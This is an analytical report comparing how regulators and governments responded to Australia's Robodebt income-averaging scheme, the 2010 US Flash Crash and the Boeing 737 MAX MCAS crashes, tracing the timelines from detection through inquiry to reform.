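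The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual welfare decisions, began rejecting debts based on averaged income in early 2017. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in several cases that year that an average did not prove a debt. Each ruling settled only the case before him, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. An appeal could have led to a public ruling, but the department did not appeal, and it did not change its method.

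The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also reported in 2017. The report criticised confusing letters, poor support for vulnerable people and the department's rollout of the scheme, but did not settle whether the debts were lawful. The anti-corruption commission has since found that a former deputy secretary of the Department of Social Services intentionally misled that investigation. When the Ombudsman checked again in 2019, the department running the scheme had improved its letters and made significant progress on the recommendations, but it was still issuing unlawful debts.

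A Senate committee recommended in June 2017 that the government suspend the online system until it had fixed the unfair procedures, but the government kept the system running.

The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that averaged tax data alone could not establish the debt, and the court made orders by consent. The government stopped relying solely on averages that month. There was no trial, although people often describe the outcome as a court ruling against the whole scheme. Amato's case probably succeeded where the earlier warnings had failed because it could have led to a binding judgment on the method. The tribunal could correct only one debt at a time, and the Ombudsman and the Senate committee could only make recommendations.

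Robodebt's detection time is hard to measure because it depends on what counts as detection. Officials had legal advice before the scheme raised its first debt, so detection took almost no time if it means that someone able to act knew of the fault, but more than four years if it means that the government accepted the fault. Better monitoring would have done little to shorten that delay, since officials already had the information.

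### The Royal Commission

The Labor Party promised a royal commission while in opposition and set one up on 18 August 2022, three months after winning office. The Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, heard 115 witnesses between October 2022 and March 2023, according to Information Age, and considered 1,092 submissions. The government gave the Commission more than 958,000 documents, according to the Commission's statement in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her report of over 990 pages, which she delivered on 7 July 2023, 323 days after the Commission was set up.

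Investigation time is measured from discovery, so it was much longer than the 323 days the Commission existed. Even if discovery came as late as the Amato orders of 27 November 2019, the findings were published 1,318 days later. The Commission existed for only a quarter of that time, and for most of the rest, the parties that had introduced Robodebt were still in government.

Two advantages probably helped the Commission work quickly. The government had already conceded the main legal point, and the ministers who ordered the inquiry had no reason to defend their opponents' scheme. An inquiry into a system that the current government still runs might have neither advantage.

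The Commission counted 57 recommendations. The government counts 56 because it treats the last one, about public access to cabinet documents, as a closing observation. On 13 November 2023, 129 days after the report, the government accepted all 56 in full or in principle but did not accept the observation. Its *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission* also announced $22.1 million over four years to carry out the recommendations.

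### Official progress

Most of the recommendations did not need legislation, as Hamilton (2023) noted in an article for Australia's Parliamentary Library. Ministers and officials could carry them out by changing procedures, training and guidance, which helps explain why the government could report early progress. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024), published a year after the response, lists 28 recommendations as implemented and 28 as ongoing.

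Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, gave a more favourable account of its own share. The Australian Government's *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage* reports that the agency had implemented 25 of its 26 recommendations, although 11 were with an independent body for final assurance. The update of the same month still listed more than one of the agency's tasks as ongoing, so the two counts, both made by the government itself, apparently used different tests of completion.

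Some reforms became law. The new Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, publishes its significant decisions, so rulings like Carney's should be harder to overlook. That month the government introduced a bill to strengthen oversight of public agencies, according to the Australian Government's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*. The bill became law in 2025. The Commission had asked for a legal duty on agency heads and public servants to assist the Ombudsman, in direct response to what went wrong in 2017.

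### The missing framework for automated decisions

The two recommendations closest to AI regulation are among the unfinished ones. Recommendation 17.1 is for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. People affected by an automated decision would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how the process works, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 is for a new or existing body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias.

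But Holmes recommended only that the government "should consider" a law and an audit body. The government could therefore accept both recommendations without committing to either reform, and in its response it promised to consider them.

The Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on 13 November 2024, exactly a year after the government's response, and closed it on 15 January 2025. It spoke to 46 stakeholders and received more than 40 submissions, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024). In August 2025 the department said it would use the results to inform its work on recommendation 17.1, but it did not mention recommendation 17.2.

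In a reply to a Senate committee on AI on 1 April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) said the department was still developing the framework, which it said was part of the response to both recommendations. In July, the government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* included a commitment to "develop a framework" for automated decisions in federal agencies, with the Attorney-General leading the work. The announcement, which Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) dates to 20 July, set no deadline and did not mention an audit body.

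Both recommendations have been accepted, but neither has been implemented or legislated. By 5 December 2026, decision time had reached 1,247 days, almost four times as long as the Commission's investigation.

On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced the only bill designed to carry them out. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let a human override high-risk ones, and offer a fast right of review. It would also generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements. Bills of this kind rarely pass without government support. OPAX's legislation-tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), records no stage after the day the bill was introduced.

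Parliament dealt much faster with a bill about payments from the second Robodebt settlement. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) shows that the government introduced it on 10 September, three days after Chaney's bill, and that it had passed both houses by 17 September. The bill was narrow and had government support, so the comparison is not quite fair to Parliament. Still, as with the Post Office Horizon convictions in Britain, legislators moved quickly to help existing victims while a rule to protect future ones waited.

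The government attributes the pace mostly to coordination. It says the framework has to be consistent with reforms to privacy and AI law, and will be technology-neutral so that it also covers AI systems. This is partly reasonable, because a law written around income averaging would already be out of date, but these aims don't obviously require more than three years. Fraser, a legal academic at the Queensland University of Technology, notes that the July 2026 priority repeats what the Commission recommended in July 2023. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reports that Patricia Sparrow, who heads the older people's organisation COTA Australia, objected to governments automating important decisions while "promising to work out the rules tomorrow".

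Two smaller rules cover part of the gap. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require the organisations it covers to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they substantially automate and what personal information they use. These statements will be general and will not explain individual decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials who commission new laws that a computer system needs express legislative authority to make a decision under an Act. This requirement would not necessarily have stopped Robodebt, because permission to use a computer could not have made a yearly average proof of what someone earned each fortnight.

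### Automation in the meantime

Agencies have kept automating decisions while the government prepares the framework, and the public often cannot tell where. In January 2026 Australia's information commissioner published a study of the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions. Only four disclosed doing so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

The clearest new problem is in aged care. In November 2025 the health department made an automated tool mandatory for setting older people's level of support at home. Human assessors collected the information but could not override a result they thought was wrong. Some people whose health had declined asked for a new assessment and were given a lower level of support. The department received 834 requests for internal review, and the Ombudsman had opened an investigation by April. On 26 October the Ombudsman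 found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to open a review process for exceptional cases in January 2027.

Official findings on the aged-care tool came about a year after it became mandatory, far sooner than with Robodebt. Whether the case counts as a recurrence depends on what the missing rule would have contained. Recommendation 17.1 covers review and transparency, and the tool already had a form of internal review, so a framework limited to those measures might not have prevented the harm. Chaney's bill probably would have, because it included a human override.

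Other automated systems are restarting or expanding. Some of the most severe automated penalties for welfare recipients were due to resume in late October 2026, after being suspended more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to follow policy. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that the employment department was changing the software and improving staff training. Advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions. In August, Parliament passed changes to the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, amid concern about automation (Weisenberger, 2026, *Robodebt encore?*). iTnews reported in July that the bill would let computer systems make determinations that involve discretion or judgement.

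### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands had a comparable failure and also legislated for compensation first. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay all their childcare benefit. One of its tools was a risk-scoring model that took nationality into account. A parliamentary committee began work in July 2020 and published *Unprecedented Injustice* on 17 December, and the government resigned the following month. In November 2022, a statute came into force that gave the parents a legal basis for compensation and debt relief but did not set general rules for how public bodies use algorithms. A broader parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy and public services began in 2022 and reported on 26 February 2024.

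## The 2010 Flash Crash and the rules for trading algorithms

US financial regulators acted much faster after the Flash Crash than Australia's government has since Robodebt. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Regulators approved a new rule 35 days later, before they had settled on a cause, and the first exchanges were ready to apply it the next day. A second reform, which created a single record of every order in the US stock market, took more than fourteen years.

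### What happened on 6 May

Prices had been falling all day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so selling E-minis protects someone who owns shares against a fall in the market. The company left the selling to an automated program. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to the regulators' joint report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

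With a target of this kind, the program's own sales can add to the trading volume that determines how much it sells next. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells about 900 in the next. If other traders pass those contracts around among themselves and volume doubles, it sells about 1,800. Much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade many times a second and rarely hold anything for long, so heavy trading was not the sign of plentiful buyers that it usually is. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

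By 2:45:28, buy orders for E-minis had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

Many individual shares kept falling. Investors had left "stop-loss" orders, which are instructions to sell if a price drops to a set level, and these added more sales to a market with few buyers. Some of the sales met "stub quotes", extremely low bids that dealers post only because they have a duty to quote a price. Some securities traded at one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, and the exchanges agreed after the close to cancel those trades. Investors who had sold at half price did not meet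 the 60% cut-off, so their trades stood. InvestmentNews' *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* (2010) put the temporary loss in market value at $862 billion.

### The sequence of rules

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts trading for a set time when a price moves by more than a set amount. The United States already had circuit breakers in 2010, but they responded to falls in the market as a whole, and the Flash Crash did not trigger them. The agencies that led the response were the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates trading in shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

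| Date | Step | Days after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2010 | Preliminary report by staff of both agencies | 12 |
| 26 May 2010 | SEC proposes a consolidated audit trail | 20 |
| 10 June 2010 | SEC approves circuit breakers for single stocks | 35 |
| 10 September 2010 | SEC extends them to more shares and some funds | 127 |
| 1 October 2010 | Agencies release the joint staff report, dated 30 September | 148 |
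| 31 May 2012 | SEC approves "limit up-limit down" | 756 |
| 18 July 2012 | SEC orders the audit trail | 804 |
| 12 May 2014 | Exchanges finish introducing limit up-limit down | 1,467 |
| 15 July 2024 | Exchanges declare the audit trail fully implemented | 5,184 |

The June 2010 rule was an interim measure. If a share's price moved by 10% or more within five minutes, every US trading venue had to stop trading it for five minutes. The rule covered only S&P 500 companies and was due to expire on 10 December (SEC, 2010). Regulators widened it that September, before the joint report came out, and again in June 2011.

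Experience showed that one mistaken trade could halt trading in a share that had nothing wrong with it, because the pause began only after a trade had taken place at an extreme price. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* gives this as the reason for limit up-limit down, which blocks the extreme trade instead. Exchanges may not execute a trade outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is normally 5% either way, so a share that has averaged $100 can trade between $95 and $105. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Trading can therefore continue through a momentary shortage of buyers, and the price can still adjust after a pause if the share's value has changed lastingly.

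### Why the first rule was quick

People noticed the crash almost immediately because everyone in the market could see the prices. No one had much reason to defend a one-cent share price, whereas the Post Office had defended Horizon for years.

The SEC also had delegated power, so Congress did not have to vote on the circuit breakers. US exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, write their own trading rules, and the SEC approves or rejects them. White & Case's *SEC Approves Stock-by-Stock “Circuit Breakers”* (2010) records that the exchanges and FINRA filed the circuit-breaker rules at the SEC's request and that the SEC approved them on an accelerated timetable so they could take effect immediately.

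Computers had recorded the whole event, so investigators could reconstruct it from data instead of relying mainly on witnesses, as a public inquiry does. For the preliminary report, the SEC analysed data on more than 19 billion traded shares, along with each exchange's best prices for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). However, the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) described the process for collecting these records as "neither standardized nor fully automated".

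Because the rule was a pilot, a badly chosen threshold would have affected only about 500 companies for six months. Regulators also had to review the rule because it had an expiry date. Expiry dates could also suit rules on AI.

Finally, the rule targeted a symptom. The preliminary report listed six working hypotheses without settling on any, and warned that further analysis might substantially alter its findings. It still said that the agencies expected the exchanges to propose circuit breakers for individual stocks, since a pause gives buyers time to return, regardless of why they left.

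### The dispute over the cause

The joint report treated the fund company's sale as the trigger, at a time when traders were already nervous and buyers were scarce. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in a statement, *Crash Cart*, that there was "no one culprit". Others suspected the high-frequency traders.

Kirilenko and colleagues tested that suspicion in a peer-reviewed study. They had a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts, with codes for the buyer and seller. They used only the three days before the crash to pick out the accounts that bought and sold all day while keeping their holdings small. They called the 16 busiest "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". They then examined, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price, and whether this changed during the crash.

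It did not change significantly for the High Frequency Traders as prices fell, but it did for the slower Market Makers. The 16 firms' combined holdings stayed below about 4,000 contracts on all four days, so the firms could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Their share of trading fell from 34% to 29% on the day of the crash.

These results do not fully clear the High Frequency Traders of blame. Shortly before the five-second pause, they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell further. They also tended to trade just ahead of price changes. On the three earlier days, they made 34% of all purchases that took up a standing offer, but 58% of those made immediately before the price rose. The study suggests that they did not start the crash and behaved much as usual during it, which meant limiting their exposure to a falling price.

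The study is not fully independent of the official account, because all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors and the joint report had drawn on an early version of their analysis. Other researchers emphasise different causes. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues summarise, argue that the usual link between the price of E-minis and that of the main S&P 500 fund may have broken down. Easley and two co-authors found abnormal trading patterns in the hours before the crash.

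Almost five years later, in April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash by "spoofing". Spoofers place large orders that they intend to cancel before anyone accepts them, to create a false impression of supply or demand. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016. His plea established that he had spoofed the market, but not how much his orders affected it on 6 May. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have settled that question, because their data covered only completed trades, not cancelled orders.

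The journal accepted their paper in June 2016, six years after the SEC had approved the first circuit breakers.

### Whether the rule needed the answer

It mostly did not, because a circuit breaker reacts to a price whether a fund's program, a high-frequency trader or a spoofer moved it. When the joint report came out, SEC chair Mary Schapiro said it reaffirmed the importance of steps the agency had already taken, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Schapiro, Kanjorski Comment on Flash Crash Report* (2010).

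One part of the early diagnosis was relevant to the new rule's design. On 6 May the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on, and some people thought this had made matters worse by sending orders to places with even fewer buyers. Investigators had not confirmed this by June, but the new rule avoided the problem by pausing trading in a share everywhere at once.

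However, a trading pause does not address the cause of a crash. Funds can still use programs that ignore price, high-frequency traders can still stop buying, and spoofers can still go undetected. Rules on any of these would have needed better evidence about what had happened in 2010.

### How well circuit breakers have worked

The evidence from SEC staff is mixed. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, compared limit up-limit down with the rule it replaced. Trading pauses became rarer in the shares of large companies but more frequent in other shares. The mechanism was partly meant to reduce obvious errors, but the number of cancelled trades, which they used as a proxy for such errors, did not fall overall. Cancellations fell during the first phase, but they also fell among shares not yet covered, so something else was probably responsible.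 The study mainly compares one circuit breaker with another and cannot show what would have happened without any.

The mechanism was severely strained on the morning of 24 August 2015, when prices plunged at the opening during a worldwide sell-off. The worst trouble was in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of assets but trade like a single share. Safeguards against a sell-off kept nearly half of the securities in these funds from starting to trade when the New York Stock Exchange opened, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Without prices for those securities, it was hard to tell what a fund was worth. The funds' own prices fell steeply, and limit up-limit down halted trading 1,278 times.

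*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) found that 302 of 1,569 funds paused at least once. It attributes the price swings to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of standing orders, much the same combination as in 2010. The funds with the largest surges were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest.

The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) found that trading in one fund halted 11 times. It also compared three funds that track the S&P 500. Two stayed fairly close to the E-mini price, but the third halted twice and strayed far from it. Between those halts, the gap between the third fund's buying and selling prices widened to more than 250 times the average, while the gap for E-minis was only about 50% wider than usual. News about the companies cannot explain the difference,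 because all three funds track the same index. The halts may have driven dealers away, or the dealers may have left first and caused the halts, but the analysis was too exploratory to establish which. An SEC study found that trading regulations and opening procedures had worsened that morning's volatility, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

The recurrence test is therefore hard to apply to August 2015. The rule was in force and worked as intended for individual shares, but it may have added to the disorder across the market. Another sudden swing, on 15 October 2014, occurred in the market for US government bonds, which the rule did not cover.

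Limit up-limit down also remained provisional for almost seven years, although the SEC had first approved the pilot for only one. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market* (2019) made it permanent by approving an amendment that also proposed periodic reviews.

### The consolidated audit trail

In 2010, regulators following an order across several exchanges had to piece together records from separate systems, which was slow and produced errors. The SEC's 2012 rule required the exchanges and FINRA to build one database that would track every order from creation to execution or cancellation, including any changes along the way. Because the database includes cancelled orders, investigators can use it to look for spoofing.

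The exchanges first had to agree on a plan, which the SEC approved in November 2016. Brokers then began reporting in phases under a 2020 order, and by September 2021 the data were reliable enough for FINRA to retire its older system. The exchanges declared the audit trail complete in July 2024. Start-up took twelve years, compared with about a day for the first circuit breakers. Much of the difference is probably because each exchange could program a trading pause into its own system, whereas the audit trail required competitors to design, pay for and run a system together.

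The system works, but its future is uncertain. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, and the 2026 budget, after cuts, is about $156 million, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Costs are higher than expected partly because the system took in 154 trillion records in 2024, while the original plan assumed about 14.6 trillion a year. A federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangements in 2025, and their replacement was challenged in March 2026.

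Because of privacy objections, the database has also been allowed since January 2026 to leave out customers' names and other identifying details. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's trades, but they have to ask brokers who the customer is.

In April 2026 the SEC opened a review of the whole system. It is asking, among other things, whether to replace the audit trail or run it directly, according to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, asks the SEC to run the system itself and pay for it out of the agency's budget from Congress. The audit trail covers shares and share options but not futures, so it still would not record the E-mini sales that the joint report identified as the trigger of the crash.

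## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. US regulators issued an interim measure nine days later, compared with 35 days for the circuit breakers that followed the Flash Crash. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed in much the same way soon after leaving Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed all 346 people on board.

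### One sensor and a repeated command

The MAX entered service in May 2017 as the fourth generation of an airliner dating from the 1960s. Boeing wanted it to fly like the older models, partly so that airlines would not have to train their pilots in simulators. It therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) describes MCAS as a way to make the MAX handle like its predecessors when its nose pointed too high. The software relied on the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this went above a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

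MCAS took its reading from a single sensor. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, the software pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. Each nose-down command could last ten seconds. Pilots could stop and reverse it with a switch, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switch, and would keep doing so until they cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. On the Lion Air flight it activated more than 20 times. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives a detailed account.

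Most pilots had never heard of MCAS, because in 2016 Boeing had asked to leave it out of the flight crew's manual. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, agreed.

As with Robodebt, some people who could have acted had seen signs of the danger before the harm began. In late 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to respond within four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. In June 2016 Boeing engineers asked what would happen if a sensor failed or MCAS activated repeatedly, but colleagues reassured them.

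### How aviation is meant to learn

Air accident investigators in most countries follow standards that the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and other countries may take part. Indonesia therefore led the Lion Air investigation, and Australia appointed a representative to it, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's notice *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

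Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. They should circulate a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final report within 12 months if possible. If they need longer, they should publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. British public inquiries have no general deadline of this kind.

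Regulators can act before investigators finish. Congress has given the FAA the power to issue airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. The FAA usually invites public comments first, but in an emergency it can skip that step and make a directive effective as soon as owners receive it.

| Date | Step | Days after the first crash |
|---|---|---|
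| 7 November 2018 | FAA issues an emergency directive | 9 |
| 11 December 2018 | FAA board reviews an internal risk estimate | 43 |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes | 132 |
| 13 March 2019 | FAA grounds the MAX | 135 |
| 25 October 2019 | Indonesia publishes its final report | 361 |
| 16 September 2020 | House committee releases its report | 688 |
| 18 November 2020 | FAA lifts the grounding, subject to a redesign | 751 |
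| 27 December 2020 | US certification Act becomes law | 790 |
| December 2022 | Ethiopia publishes its final report | About 1,500 |

Indonesia met the 12-month target with four days to spare. Ethiopia released an interim report one day before the first anniversary of its crash, but its final report took 45 months.

If discovery came no later than the FAA's directive, Indonesia's investigation took at least 352 days from discovery. That is fast compared with a British inquiry. But the second crash came only 123 days after the directive, so even an investigation half as long would have finished too late, and only an interim measure could have prevented the crash.

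### What the emergency directive did

The directive gave airlines three days to revise the MAX's flight manual. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) put the cost at one hour's work, or $85, for each of the 45 aircraft on the US register. The revision added a list of the signs of a false sensor reading and an instruction to follow the existing procedure for a "runaway" stabiliser, one that moves without being commanded to. The FAA called the directive "interim action", and it did not change the software or the sensor.

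The directive did not mention MCAS either. An early draft had, but the FAA removed the reference. Stephen Dickson, who later became head of the agency, told the House committee that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency, when responding mattered more than diagnosing the fault. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed. She told the committee that the warnings a pilot would get from a faulty sensor differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, so pilots would take longer to recognise the problem. She also criticised the FAA for not requiring training.

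The directive probably had a bigger weakness than not naming MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines three days after the directive, at their request, and newspapers were reporting on it within 48 hours. By March 2019, a MAX pilot could have known what MCAS was and still had very little time to respond to it.

A false reading also set off several other warnings, including a device that shakes the control column. The committee cites a doctoral study which found that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to regain their full mental abilities after a startling event. An alert meant to show pilots that the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing had known about this fault since August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

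Flight data showed that the Ethiopian crew followed part of the procedure by cutting the power to the stabiliser's motor, but they could not then move the stabiliser by hand. Power to the motor later returned, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off. The directive was based on the assumption that pilots could reliably recover from a fault that the software kept repeating.

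### The estimate of 15 more crashes

Within five weeks of the Lion Air crash, FAA staff had estimated that leaving MCAS unchanged would lead to more than 15 further fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet, even with the directive in force. They assumed the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and fly for about 30 years.

The FAA still let the aircraft fly because it expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. A rough calculation may help explain why waiting seemed acceptable. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years of service. A fleet of 400 flying from December to July would accumulate about 267 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash before the fix would be about one in 36.

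But the FAA's estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If ten in 100 failed, the expected number of crashes would be ten times as high, and the chance of at least one before July would be about one in four. The FAA had little evidence on which figure was more accurate. The transportation department's inspector general later found that the agency lacked measurements of how pilots react to unusual situations, and that it had not updated its guidance on post-accident risk assessment in more than a decade, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*.

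According to HSToday, the inspector general found that the FAA followed its own process after the crashes. So better compliance would not have been enough. Congress also ordered a review of the risk method by the National Academy of Sciences, which made 13 recommendations, according to FLYING.

It is unclear how far up the FAA the estimate went. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, told the House committee's staff that he did not know its details, and the FAA would not tell the committee who else had seen it. In February 2019, Bahrami and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAXs between the two crashes.

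Dickson said in written answers that the FAA had known after the Lion Air crash that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. At an earlier hearing, in December 2019, he had said that the agency did not yet know the cause for certain at the time, which is its strongest defence. But when it issued the directive, it had already decided that the permanent fix was a design change. What it knew was probably enough to justify mandatory training or a stricter limit on how long the old software could stay in use, though it did not prove that the MAX should have been grounded in November 2018.

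### The grounding and the redesign

By 12 March 2019, two days after the Ethiopian crash, authorities in China, Britain, Australia and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening, the FAA said it had "no basis" for doing the same. It grounded the plane the next day, after Boeing showed officials that the two flights had followed similar paths and that the Ethiopian aircraft's flaps had been retracted, the setting in which MCAS operates.

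The inspector general reviewed FAA emails from those days and found that they supported the agency's explanation that it had wanted more detailed data. The first flight data were too coarse to compare with Lion Air's, and some early information suggested that MCAS might not be involved. The other countries acted on the resemblance between the crashes without waiting for that comparison. In January 2024, after part of the fuselage of a 737-9 MAX blew out over Portland, Oregon, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft within hours.

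In November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that a software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish", but it took nearly two years. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that the agency, Boeing and outside reviewers identified seven safety issues that contributed to the accidents. Boeing's new software used both flight control computers at once. Engineers also found faults unrelated to MCAS, such as wire bundles that ran too close together.

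The permanent directive, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, replaced the emergency one. It required the new software, rerouted wiring, a test of the angle-of-attack sensors and a check flight for each aircraft before it returned to service. The FAA had proposed these changes in August 2020 and invited comments, a step it had skipped in 2018. The grounding lasted 616 days.

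The redesign came too late by the recurrence test, because a second crash had already happened. But airlines keep a type of aircraft for decades, so a finding from 2018 still applied to almost every MAX in 2020.

### What crews and mechanics contributed

The Lion Air crash had several causes besides Boeing's design. Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), the report concluded that Boeing set off the chain of events but that the disaster would not have happened without the other factors.

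Five of the nine contributing factors concerned the aircraft's design, certification and manuals. Three concerned maintenance and record-keeping. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and investigators could not establish that mechanics had tested it properly after fitting it. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, when the crew regained control by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor. They did not fully record this near miss, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew what had happened. A complete log entry might have kept the aircraft on the ground.

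The last factor was the crew's handling of the emergency. The pilots did not manage the many warnings effectively, carry out the checklist well or communicate clearly, and some of these weaknesses had appeared earlier in their training. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) also lists a lack of proper pilot training among the major contributors.

The same disagreement followed Ethiopia's report in 2022. US and French investigators accepted that MCAS played a central part, but objected that the report said too little about the crew's performance.

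Both criticisms have merit, and better maintenance might have saved the Lion Air flight. But the second crash involved a different airline, with different pilots and mechanics. Both accidents involved a system that depended on one sensor and on a fast, correct response from the crew. A better-trained crew would have had a better chance, which is also a reason to doubt a safety measure that assumed 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly.

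The House report criticizes Boeing and the FAA more harshly than Indonesia's report does. The committee's Republicans called the House report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the report's evidence comes from internal Boeing emails and the FAA's risk estimate, which do not depend on the committee's politics.

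### The 2020 certification Act

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed how it had approved MCAS and, in a draft report of February 2019, found no breach of the regulations by Boeing. The House committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, since two aircraft of a model that complied with them had crashed within five months.

Congress responded by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020 as part of a large spending package. Decision time was 429 days, counted from Indonesia's final report. Counting from the House report would give only 102 days, which understates how long Congress took, because senators had proposed a first version of the Act in June 2020, three months before that report (Insurance Journal, 2020).

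The Act mainly targeted the system under which the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of employees in this role said they had experienced undue pressure. The Act strengthened the FAA's supervision of these arrangements and ordered an independent review of Boeing's, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. The Act also required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks, and gave whistleblowers new protection.

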